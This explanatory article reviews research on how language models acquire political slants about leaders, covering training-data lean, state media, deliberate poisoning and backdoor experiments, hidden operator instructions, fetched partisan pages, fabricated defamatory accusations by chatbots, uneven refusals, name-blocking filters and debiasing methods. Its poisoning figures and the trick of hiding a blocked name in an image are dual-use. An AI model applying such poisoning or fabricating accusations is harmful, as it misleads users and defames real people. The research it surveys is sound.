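| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, main collection | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
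| OLMo 3, later and more filtered collection | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3, instruction tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3, preference alignment | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

In tests, the labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A separate count of news articles, classified by their publishers' known leanings, also showed more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in the three collections it covered.

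The researchers next compared the text with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the collection's stance is

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against give 0.5. To find the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European voting guides and collected 2,160 answers to each, in many wordings. The stances of the models and of their training text correlated at 0.88 on average.

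Each of those correlations is based on only eight points. The four collections used for next-word training also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo's stances would presumably match Falcon's training text nearly as well as OLMo's own. If so, the match does not show that a model's particular training text shaped its views. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associative rather than causal.

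Their findings are also about policies rather than people. An article supporting renewable energy counts as left-leaning even if it names no politician, and a right-leaning article may consist entirely of complaints about Joe Biden. A surplus of left-leaning text therefore doesn't necessarily mean a surplus of hostile text about right-wing leaders.

### Further training on partisan text and state news

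In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) changed the training text rather than only measuring it. They trained two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further on six collections of left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, with one collection from news sites and one from Reddit for each leaning. They had the models respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz that scores social and economic views from -10 to 10, before and after this training.

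Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to -3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts, but most shifts were small. On average, social media text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news changed it by 0.64. The researchers had removed hateful posts beforehand, so ordinary partisan writing was enough to produce these shifts. They also trained RoBERTa on text from before and after Trump's rise in politics, and the later text usually moved it further from the centre, but none of these experiments measured attitudes to Trump himself.

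The closest experiment on named leaders is part of Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They took Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, and trained copies of it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles scripted by the Chinese government;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the first group by topic and date;
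- a random sample of Chinese web pages.

After standard instruction tuning in English, each copy of the model answered 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

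The matched articles were also in Chinese and covered similar events on similar dates, so neither the language nor the events can explain the extra effect, and the way the articles were written must have mattered.

Waight and colleagues also looked for such text in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models. About 1.64% of its Chinese documents overlapped heavily with scripted articles or with news from a state-backed app. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. A model trained on CulturaX would therefore learn about Xi Jinping from official wording far more than the overall figure suggests. The share of state media can be higher in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million articles from state media, found that state media make up as much as 17.8%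 of web data in Uyghur.

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that were not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time. The FavScore study found that most models rated even democratic leaders higher in Mandarin, but a general tendency to answer more favourably in Chinese does not explain the result, at least in this test.

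An audit of 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere found a similar pattern. The less free a country's media, the more the answers to prompts in its language tended to favour the people in power. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern in a later test of GPT-5.5.

### Text aimed at one name

Other researchers have deliberately added slanted text about one person or company to training data to see what a model learns. They study this as a security risk, but the results are also evidence about what causes these associations, because the researchers know exactly what they changed.

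In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) added negative answers about Biden to the instruction-tuning data of Alpaca, a small chat model built on Meta's first Llama. When these made up 0.1% of the data, the share of negative answers to new questions about Biden rose from 0% to 40%. The table shows the result at 1%.

| Subject of the questions | Negative answers, original model | Negative answers, altered model |
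|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| Kamala Harris | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 35.5% | 36.0% |

A model can thus acquire a negative association with one politician that barely affects its answers about his vice president or main opponent. As a control, the researchers added the same questions about Biden to the training data with ordinary answers, and only 0.5% of the resulting model's answers were negative, so the hostile content caused the change rather than the additional mentions of Biden.

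Neutral text about Biden weakened the effect. With a fixed amount of hostile material in the tuning data, adding twice as much neutral material reduced the share of negative answers from 44.5% to 13%. This suggests that the proportion of hostile text about a person matters as well as the amount.

Yan and colleagues also tried to turn the model against OpenAI and against abortion. Negative answers rose to 72% for OpenAI but only to 32% for abortion. Most of the difference seems to lie in how easily each subject lends itself to negative answers. When a stronger model was explicitly told to be negative, it managed 76.5% on the questions about OpenAI, 44% on those about Biden and 34% on those about abortion, and the altered model came close to these limits on all three subjects. This explanation is simpler than the one Yan and colleagues suggest, which is that a subject with a long history in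 the training text is harder to shift. Theirs would imply that famous leaders are partly protected by the text that already exists about them.

The study's figure for Trump may be its most relevant, because nobody deliberately trained the model to produce that result. The original model gave negative answers to more than a third of the questions about him and to none of those about Biden, although both sets asked for the same kinds of writing. ChatGPT rated the answers, so its associations could account for part of the gap. It is also unclear whether the association came from Llama's web text or from Alpaca's tuning examples, which an OpenAI model had written.

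Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested the earlier stage by training small models from scratch. They mixed in small amounts of text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Unaltered base models did so 52% to 55% of the time. When slanted text made up a thousandth of the training text, the rate rose by about 20 percentage points at every model size.

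Even one part in 100,000 raised the preference by 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. Larger models seem to pick up a faint pattern more readily, which would fit the stronger political lean that the audits of swapped names found in them. Text about a prominent president could plausibly exceed one part in 100,000 of a web collection. But the planted text always favoured the same company, while ordinary text about a president includes praise, criticism and a lot of routine reporting.

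### What later tuning adds and hides

Graf and colleagues then gave their models ordinary instruction tuning with no slanted text. The table shows how many percentage points of preference remained in the models with the most slanted training text.

| Model size, in parameters | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
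| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

After tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. Tuning therefore weakened an association that it was not designed to address. It is uncertain whether tuning removed the association or only hid it. The researchers tested the tuned models in a chat format, and the preference might still appear in other kinds of text.

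The effect of the Chinese news survived tuning much better, in a model ten times the size of Graf's largest. One possible reason is that Llama was trained on the articles immediately before tuning, while the text about companies was scattered throughout training. Another is that the tuning was in English and the questions were in Chinese, so the tuning may have left the Chinese associations largely untouched. If that is right, a chatbot tuned mainly in English could sound balanced about a leader in English but keep the slant of its training text when it answers in other languages.

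Tuning can also add a slant, as the experiment with Biden showed. Ceron and colleagues could examine every stage of training only for OLMo 3. Its tuning data contained fewer political documents than the original text, but the mix was more lopsided. Stances were significantly stronger in the instruction-tuning data than in the original text on five of the eight issues. Yet the base model already leaned in the same directions, and its correlation with its training text was 0.91 to 0.92, compared with 0.96 after instruction tuning.

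Rozado notes that this appears to conflict with results from political questionnaires, where tuned models show a strong ideology and base models don't. But base models often fail to answer the questions, and their incoherent replies average out near the centre. Tuning may create a model's political lean, or it may only let an existing lean show up in its answers. Name swaps are better suited to comparing base and tuned models because researchers can read the probabilities of labels directly from a base model. In the clearest such comparison, the base versions of two Qwen3 models leaned more than the tuned versions.

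Human raters could pass on their own dislikes during preference alignment by choosing the less flattering of two answers about a leader. The Polish sentiment study is a precedent, since the researchers traced most of a party bias to texts that a few students had rated. To measure the raters' effect on a chatbot, a developer could tune the same base model with preferences from politically different groups of raters, then compare how each version responds when leaders' names are swapped. Counting left-leaning documents in the tuning data is not enough, because the count does not show which answers about which people the raters preferred.

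Company policy can also keep a model from expressing what it has learned. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes biases that a model inherits from society's writing from restrictions that companies impose because the state requires them. China's rules for generative AI oblige companies to restrict politically sensitive content. A Chinese model's favorable descriptions of Xi Jinping could therefore come from its training text, the rules, or both.

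Waight and colleagues tested American models and found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about China's leaders were also more favourable in Chinese. These companies do not have to tune their models to satisfy the Chinese government, so the effect evidently does not require censorship of the company. Censorship could still add to the effect in Chinese models, and a refusal to discuss a leader is more likely to come from policy than from a pattern in the news.

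### Instructions from the operator

Companies usually begin each conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that users do not normally see. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line, and a senior engineer there said that an employee had added it without approval. That May, xAI acknowledged that another change had steered Grok towards a particular political topic. Waight and colleagues cite the May episode as an example of direct control by a developer.

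An instruction like the one in February leaves the model's weights unchanged. Any negative association with Trump that Grok had learned remained while the instruction was in place, and it could affect answers again once xAI removed it. When a chatbot suddenly changes how it treats one leader, the cause may therefore be an instruction rather than training.

The case also shows a weakness in many tests. Researchers often send their questions through a company's developer interface, which may not apply the instructions used in the public app. They could miss favouritism that the app's instructions require, or find a negative association that those instructions suppress.

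### Text fetched at answer time

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so their description of a candidate may depend on pages that did not exist when the model was trained. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots before the 2026 American midterm elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Two news researchers described the result in *Politico* as "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

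NewsGuard sells labels that tell users which news sources to trust, so it benefits if people worry about this. The 48.2% figure counts citations, so it is not the share of answers that were biased. An answer could cite a partisan site only for the date of a debate.

A test by the American broadcaster NPR better shows how fetched text can shape a description. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) examines a network of sites of unknown origin that support candidates in close races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those tested, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published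 16 stories, all about McCann.

A model has probably learned little about McCann, a state legislator, so a handful of pages can supply most of what it writes about McCann. Similar pages would presumably have less effect for Trump, because the model already associates so much else with him. The product also matters, since Google's services avoided promoting the sites.

Chatbots do not repeat everything they find. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed its test less often than search engines, although the two cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates. The comparison is rough because the standards differed. Chatbot failures included repeating a false story as true or leaving a false premise unchallenged, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page were false.

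### From planted text to ordinary coverage

In the 2026 audit of swapped names, the open-weight models judged only short invented sentences, so the low scores for Trump and Marine Le Pen must come from the models' weights rather than from fetched pages or hidden instructions. The comparison of the Qwen3 models suggests that much of the lean was there before instruction tuning, though it covers only one model family and tests political groups rather than individual leaders.

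It is harder to establish whether ordinary negative coverage caused the association. The studies of Wikipedia and of open training collections examine text that people wrote for ordinary reasons, but they do not test the effect of changing it. The experiments with Biden and with rival companies alter the text and show that slanted writing about a name can cause a slanted response to it. However, their text was far more uniform than news coverage, and the dilution result suggests that mixed coverage would have a weaker effect.

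The experiment with Chinese news comes closest to natural conditions, because people wrote the articles for human readers, but it made the model more favourable, not less. Waight and colleagues also expect such influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases, and uses a language that is rare in the training text and spoken mainly in one country. English-language criticism of an American president meets only the first condition well, because thousands of journalists word it differently and English dominates most training collections.

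A more direct test would start from an open collection of training text such as OLMo's and train three otherwise identical models. The first would be trained on the whole collection, the second without the negative passages about one leader, and the third without an equal number of neutral passages about the same leader. If only the second model's output became more favorable to the leader in a name-swap test, negative coverage would be the cause. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model in about nine hours on four machines, so a university laboratory could run a small version of this experiment. A model of that size might contain too little information about most politicians for the result to apply to current chatbots, so it makes sense to begin with someone as famous as Trump.

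## When an association becomes a false accusation

A negative association usually affects tone, but a chatbot can also falsely state that a person committed a crime. This can happen when it links the person to the right scandal but gives them the wrong role, since counts of nearby words do not record who did what.

### The mayor who exposed a bribery scandal

In 2005, Brian Hood was chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. He discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it, and the court case that followed lasted nearly a decade. By 2023 he was mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne. According to Fortune (2023), his constituents began telling him that ChatGPT was generating claims that he had served time in prison for bribery.

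The Washington Post's *ChatGPT falsely told voters their mayor was jailed for bribery* (2023) describes answers in which Hood, the mayor, had pleaded guilty to corruption and authorised payments to an arms dealer to win a Malaysian contract. Hood told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that ChatGPT's answers also included a 30-month jail sentence for him. The same answers contained whole paragraphs with correct names, dates and places.

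Those correct paragraphs suggest that ChatGPT had learned a good deal about the scandal but got Hood's role wrong. Co-occurrence is a plausible reason, since most text about his role would also mention bribes, charges and guilty pleas. But outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI has not published the training text.

Co-occurrence also doesn't fully explain the 30-month prison sentence. Once a model has written that a man pleaded guilty to bribery, a prison term is a likely continuation. So the association may have determined Hood's role, with ordinary next-word prediction producing the details.

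### The reporter accused of crimes he had covered

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on trials in Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, which described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that all three descriptions matched defendants in cases he had covered. Copilot also gave his address and telephone number.

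This is better evidence for co-occurrence than Hood's case. An invented criminal record is unlikely to match several unrelated trials that had only the reporter in common. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, gives co-occurrence as the explanation in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), but he inferred it from the answers without testing it.

Even if Thorne is right, the error may not have come from training. Copilot cited sources for its answers, so it may have misread pages it had just fetched. Most of those sources were irrelevant, including videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*. After the German broadcaster SWR reported the case, Copilot used that report to answer correctly that an AI system had falsely accused Bernklau.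 His name still appeared next to the crimes in SWR's report, but this time his role was stated explicitly.

### Marsha Blackburn and Gemma

In the autumn of 2025, someone asked Gemma, a Google model with downloadable weights, "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" Blackburn is a Republican senator from Tennessee. Gemma fabricated an accusation by a state trooper during a 1987 campaign for the state senate, involving prescription drugs and non-consensual acts, and gave links to news articles as support.

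Blackburn (2025) set out the errors in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 30 October. Nobody had made such an accusation, the trooper did not exist, and the campaign took place in 1998. The links led to error pages or unrelated articles. At a Senate hearing the day before, Blackburn had raised other false output from Gemma, that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that she had publicly defended him. A Google vice president replied that hallucinations, the usual term for a model's false statements, were a known problem and that the company was working to reduce them.

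Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models. According to Outlook Business, Google explained that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, a use the company had not intended. Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface.

Blackburn was not satisfied with Google's written reply. According to a statement of 21 November, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Google described such errors as unavoidable in all language models. She answered that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times, so removing it from one website did not contain it. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. This shows that Gemma's answer was avoidable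 but doesn't explain why Gemma gave it.

Blackburn asked whether the answer came from training data, later tuning or the way the model ran, and she complained that Google's reply did not explain how it happened. The available evidence suggests that the model more likely invented the accusation than confused her role in a real event. Hood's case involved a real scandal and Bernklau's involved real trials, but there was no allegation against Blackburn for the model to misread. The user's question also named the crime, and a model that tends to go along with a question's premise could produce a similar story about almost anyone.

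An association could still have made a "yes" answer more likely. Blackburn's explanation is bias against conservatives, but two false stories about conservatives cannot establish that without a comparison. Because Gemma's weights are downloadable, a researcher could give it the same question about every senator and about invented senators. If Gemma produced accusations against the invented senators just as often, the question would be the main cause. If it produced more against Republicans than against Democrats with similar press coverage, Blackburn's explanation would have some support.

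### How often the more common answer wins

Experiments on factual questions better show how often co-occurrence misleads a model. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-J, an early open model whose training text is public. They asked it to complete statements such as "Yutaka Abe died in", then counted how many training documents contained both the subject and each possible answer. The model answered that Abe, a film director, died in Tokyo. His name appeared with Tokyo in 43 documents and with Kyoto, the correct answer, in 14.

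In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the correct one did. The proportion was much higher when the correct answer was rare.

| Average share of the subject's documents that contain the correct answer | Errors in which the wrong answer was more common |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 72% | 15% |
| 37% | 42% |
| 18% | 56% |
| 9% | 70% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 2% | 85% |
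| 1% | 95% |

The bottom rows are less dramatic than they look, because if the correct answer appears in only 1% of the documents about a person, almost any plausible wrong answer will be more common, whatever made the model choose it. Co-occurrence is also often a good guide to the correct answer. A program that always chose the most common candidate of the right kind got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J.

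Newer models make the same kind of error. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players, and used Wikipedia to estimate how often names appear together. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (a late 2023 version of GPT-3.5) appeared with the subject of the question more often than the correct answer did. One typical mistake was to name a film's producer instead of its director. In most errors, though, the wrong answer did not appear with the subject more often than the correct one. When ChatGPT named the wrong director, a median of two Wikipedia pages mentioned both that person and the film, compared with five for the real director.

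Both studies found correlations, so they cannot show that co-occurrence caused the errors. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) changed the training text instead. They invented 50 pairs of people who had four facts in common, then further trained three models on text about them, varying how much more often one of the shared facts appeared with one person than with the other. As this imbalance grew, questions that mentioned the fact pushed the models more strongly towards the person it appeared with more often. The effect, measured in average log probability per token, rose from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3, from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.002 to 0.06 in Llama 3.2.

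Tong and colleagues describe such errors as a competition between two associations, each of which leads to a different answer. Under some simplifying assumptions,

P(right) / P(wrong) ∝ (π_right / π_wrong) × (P(*q* | right) / P(*q* | wrong)),

where π is how common an association is in the training text and *q* is the question. Suppose that, in text about bribery cases, the people named are defendants nine times as often as whistleblowers. Suppose also that the wording of a question about Hood fits "whistleblower" three times as well as "defendant". If nothing else affects the choice, the odds of the right answer are 1/9 × 3, or 1 to 3, and the model would call Hood a defendant 75% of the time. It could do so even if it had learned the truth about him.

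A strong association does not always lead to an error. Tong and colleagues gave a model questions with two scientists as possible answers and found that details in the question were tied more closely to one scientist than to the other. These ties were about as strong when the model answered correctly as when it did not. Whether it answered correctly depended on whether the rest of the question outweighed them. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) attributes false answers to competition between common and rare knowledge as well as to gaps in the training data.

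These experiments make the co-occurrence explanation of the Hood and Bernklau cases more credible, but none of them involved accusations, so they cannot show how often a chatbot mistakes a whistleblower for a criminal.

### Blocking a name

After Hood complained, OpenAI corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when users asked about him. Microsoft tried to remove the claims about Bernklau, but they reappeared within days.

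In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped working whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the television journalist David Faber, and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT had earlier invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, citing a newspaper article that did not exist.

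The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's developer interface, which suggests that a filter was cutting off the answers and the model itself had not changed. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block. It did not explain the other blocks, except to say that ChatGPT may withhold some information to protect people's privacy. Hood and Turley were probably blocked because of complaints about false statements, but Zittrain said he had never asked for a block.

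A filter that matches the letters of a name affects everyone who has that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Someone could also use a blocked name to disrupt ChatGPT on purpose. One engineer hid "David Mayer" in faint type in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. A website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from processing its pages.

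Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* describes how name matching harmed David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias, so the professor had trouble travelling and sending money until his death in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to ChatGPT's block on the name.

A filter also harms the people it is meant to protect. Turley complained of being "effectively erased" after reporting the error. If a chatbot blocks a mayor's name, voters can't use it to learn about his record, including his achievements. Blocking a president's name would be even less practical, because it comes up in so many ordinary requests.

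### Claims in court

Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023, the first step in an Australian defamation claim, but he never sued. Ars Technica reported that the matter ended that April, when OpenAI agreed to filter the statements. But Hood told The Courier that the company at first ignored the letter, then replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. He dropped the case mainly because of the cost, and OpenAI's corrections had also reduced the damages he could expect. Wilding (2024) identifies another obstacle, proving that enough people had seen the false answers to justify a large award.

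Blackburn called Gemma's answer "an act of defamation" in a letter, not a lawsuit. The court decisions that could guide a politician come from cases brought by other people.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a legal complaint accused him of embezzling from a gun-rights group. A Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025. *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Benesch, explains that the court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that answers may be wrong, and found no negligence. The journalist had not republished the claim, and Walters admitted it had done him no actual harm.

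A politician might have better evidence of harm, since Hood's constituents had come across the accusation themselves. But American law makes defamation harder for public officials to prove, because they must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A company that keeps distributing a false claim after a complaint would have a weaker defense than one that had never heard of it.

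Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over claims that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and the company settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias in AI. In October 2025 he sued Google over false accusations from Gemma and other models. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost its attempt to have the case dismissed. 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of such disputes up to mid-November, notes that the Delaware judge did not decide whether the statements were false or whether Google was liable for them.

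German prosecutors rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person had written the accusations. However, MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court held Google legally liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google is contesting the ruling.

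## Reducing the effect, and what even-handed treatment requires

Blocking a politician's name prevents false accusations, but it also prevents every true and useful answer about that politician. Other remedies weaken the name's effect on the output. How much they should weaken it depends on the task, because a method that improves a toxicity filter could ruin a biography.

### Three cases

Sometimes the text already settles the answer. A sentence in which X takes a company's money and then votes for its bill describes the same conflict of interest whoever X is. The name should make no difference, so any change in the output after a name swap is an error. (Comparisons with Hitler or Gandhi don't belong here, because the name is part of what they mean.)

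Other questions, such as "Does this senator have a criminal conviction?", are about a person's record and should get different answers when the records differ. A chatbot that played down one senator's conviction to make two senators look alike would mislead its users. Testers cannot detect this mistake by swapping names, so they have to compare the answers with the facts. Emphasis matters too, since two biographies can both be accurate while only one opens with a scandal. A tester could check whether the model's summaries mention a conviction for every leader who has one.

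The hardest requests are for a judgement on a leader about whom informed people disagree. The answer to "Was Trump a good president?" depends partly on facts about the economy, the courts and immigration, and partly on how much weight each deserves, which fact-checking cannot settle.

### What fair treatment means

One view is that a model should treat comparable leaders alike. Prabhakaran and colleagues mention two versions of this idea from research on fairness. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment, so applying it takes detailed knowledge of each person. Group fairness compares the results for whole groups, such as parties, which requires sorting people into categories.

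It is difficult to decide which politicians are comparable. Two presidents held the same office, but their supporters and opponents disagree about whether they behaved similarly, so matching them on conduct assumes an answer to that dispute. Testers could avoid some of this problem with narrower comparisons, such as how a model describes two leaders who each lost a major court case.

A second view is that accuracy should come first, even when it produces unequal descriptions. If one leader has a worse record than another, a model that describes both in the same tone gives a false impression of at least one. This argument is convincing for questions about a leader's record. But a model learns about leaders from a skewed sample of what they did, so it can state only true facts and still give the impression that scandals took up most of a leader's career.

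A third view is that a chatbot should decline to give its own verdict on contested leaders and offer facts and arguments instead. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could shift public opinion if it gave them all the same verdict. But a chatbot can apply this rule unequally, as when Claude wrote protest flyers against Trump but refused to write one against Erdoğan. Somebody also has to decide which leaders are still contested, since few people want a chatbot to be noncommittal about Stalin.

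Buyl and colleagues doubt that full neutrality is possible. They cite the philosophers Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who argued that the idea of ideological neutrality is ill-posed and can even do harm. They also draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks a healthy democracy lets opposing views compete openly rather than suppressing the differences. They therefore compare models with one another instead of measuring each model's distance from a supposedly neutral point.

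They want regulators to prevent a few models from dominating the market and to require companies to disclose the design choices that affect a model's ideology. They also suggest models that users can adjust to the political position they choose. This would make the slant visible, but a variety of models does little for someone who uses only one. People might also choose the model that is most favorable to the leaders they already support.

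The four views conflict mainly over contested judgements. Doubts about neutrality do not justify a classifier that changes its label with the leader's name when the rest of the sentence settles the answer. They also do not justify a model that invents a criminal conviction. Most of the technical remedies address the classifier problem, where the name should have no effect.

### Averaging over names

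For a classifier that its users cannot retrain, Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest averaging the scores for several names. A program puts each name on a fixed list into the comment, scores every version, and reports the average:

*g*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ_i *f*(*x_i*),

where *x_i* is the comment with the *i*-th name and *n* is the number of names. For the sentences about hating Justin Timberlake, Katy Perry, Taylor Swift and Rihanna, the average is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.74 + 0.69) / 4, or 0.78. All four sentences now receive that score.

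This method makes the decisions consistent but not necessarily correct. The filter used to remove two of the four sentences with a cut-off of either 0.75 or 0.80. It would now remove all four at 0.75 and none at 0.80. It would also give "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" the same score, so the method suits only comments in which the name should not matter.

Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed this without testing it. The main drawback is computing time, since a list of 100 names means scoring every comment 100 times. The choice of names also matters, because a list of controversial people would inflate every comment's score.

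The scores are guaranteed to be equal only if the program also uses the same list for every comment. If it adds the comment's own name to 19 others, that name still contributes a twentieth of the average, so a gap of 0.21 between two names would shrink to about 0.01.

The individual scores are useful even without averaging. If a comment scores above the cut-off with some names and below it with others, a website could send it to a human moderator. Researchers who use a language model as a judge could likewise compare its label probabilities across names and exclude the sentences whose label depends on the name.

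### Changing the training

Prabhakaran and colleagues also suggest varying the names in the training data, again without reporting results. Suppose a classifier learns from 100 comments about leader A, 60 of which raters labelled toxic, and 100 about leader B, 20 of which they labelled toxic. A's name is then evidence of toxicity. If a developer adds a copy of each comment with the names exchanged and the label unchanged, each leader appears in 200 comments, 80 of them toxic. The name no longer helps the classifier predict the label, so it has to rely on the other words.

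Exchanging names takes little effort for short labelled comments, but doing so in the text from which a chatbot learns facts would teach it that B committed A's crimes. Exchanging names also leaves any association from earlier training in place, although the classifier is less likely to use it.

Changes to the training data have had mixed results. Removing texts that named politicians closed most of the party gap in the Polish sentiment study, but extra training on RACE only halved the flips caused by the name "Hillary".

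A developer can instead penalise a model during training whenever its output depends on the name. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed an early version for text generators in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. In simplified form, the training program minimises

loss = (next-word loss) + λ × *d*(*h*(*x*), *h*(*x′*)),

where *x′* is the text *x* with one name or term replaced, *h* is the model's internal representation of a text, and *d* is the distance between two representations. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. The larger λ is, the more the program pushes the model to treat both versions alike.

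The method narrowed the differences in sentiment, and the models still predicted text about as well as before. But if the penalty is too strong, a model starts to ignore its subject. The experiments varied countries, occupations and ordinary first names, which seldom justify a difference in tone. The same penalty applied to political leaders would push a model to write similar things about Stalin and Jacinda Ardern. The penalty therefore makes more sense for a classifier than for a chatbot that has to answer questions about a leader's record.

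### Hiding the name

A simpler remedy is to remove the name before the model reads the text. *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2023) replaces the name with a placeholder and tells the model that it could stand for any of several similar entities. For instance, a prompt might list Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau as people LEADER could stand for. This shows that the text is about a national leader but hides which one. The method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by up to 20.5 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions where the passage contradicted what the model had learned.

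A placeholder based on similar entities could still carry much of the same negative association, depending on how those entities are chosen. If a program chose substitutes for Trump by finding leaders whom the model represents similarly, it might pick Silvio Berlusconi and Marine Le Pen, who also scored far below average in the audits.

The invented names used as a control in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* also served as a remedy, since they made the labels more consistent. The researchers caution that replacing real names removes some context, and that correcting one task does not guarantee neutrality in others. They also recommend repeating the tests as politics and models change, since a politician's reputation can change greatly within a few years.

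A program has to find every nickname, title and pronoun that refers to the person and replace them consistently. Even then, a mention of Mar-a-Lago would be enough for most models to identify Trump. Removing such clues hides more, but it can also remove information the model needs. This is probably why Plisiecki's 2026 emotion model, which never receives the words themselves, was less accurate.

Another recent approach removes the partisan component of the model's internal activity without changing the text, as Tam did with Llama. Tam's published examples don't show how reliable the method is or how much it would reduce accuracy on other tasks.

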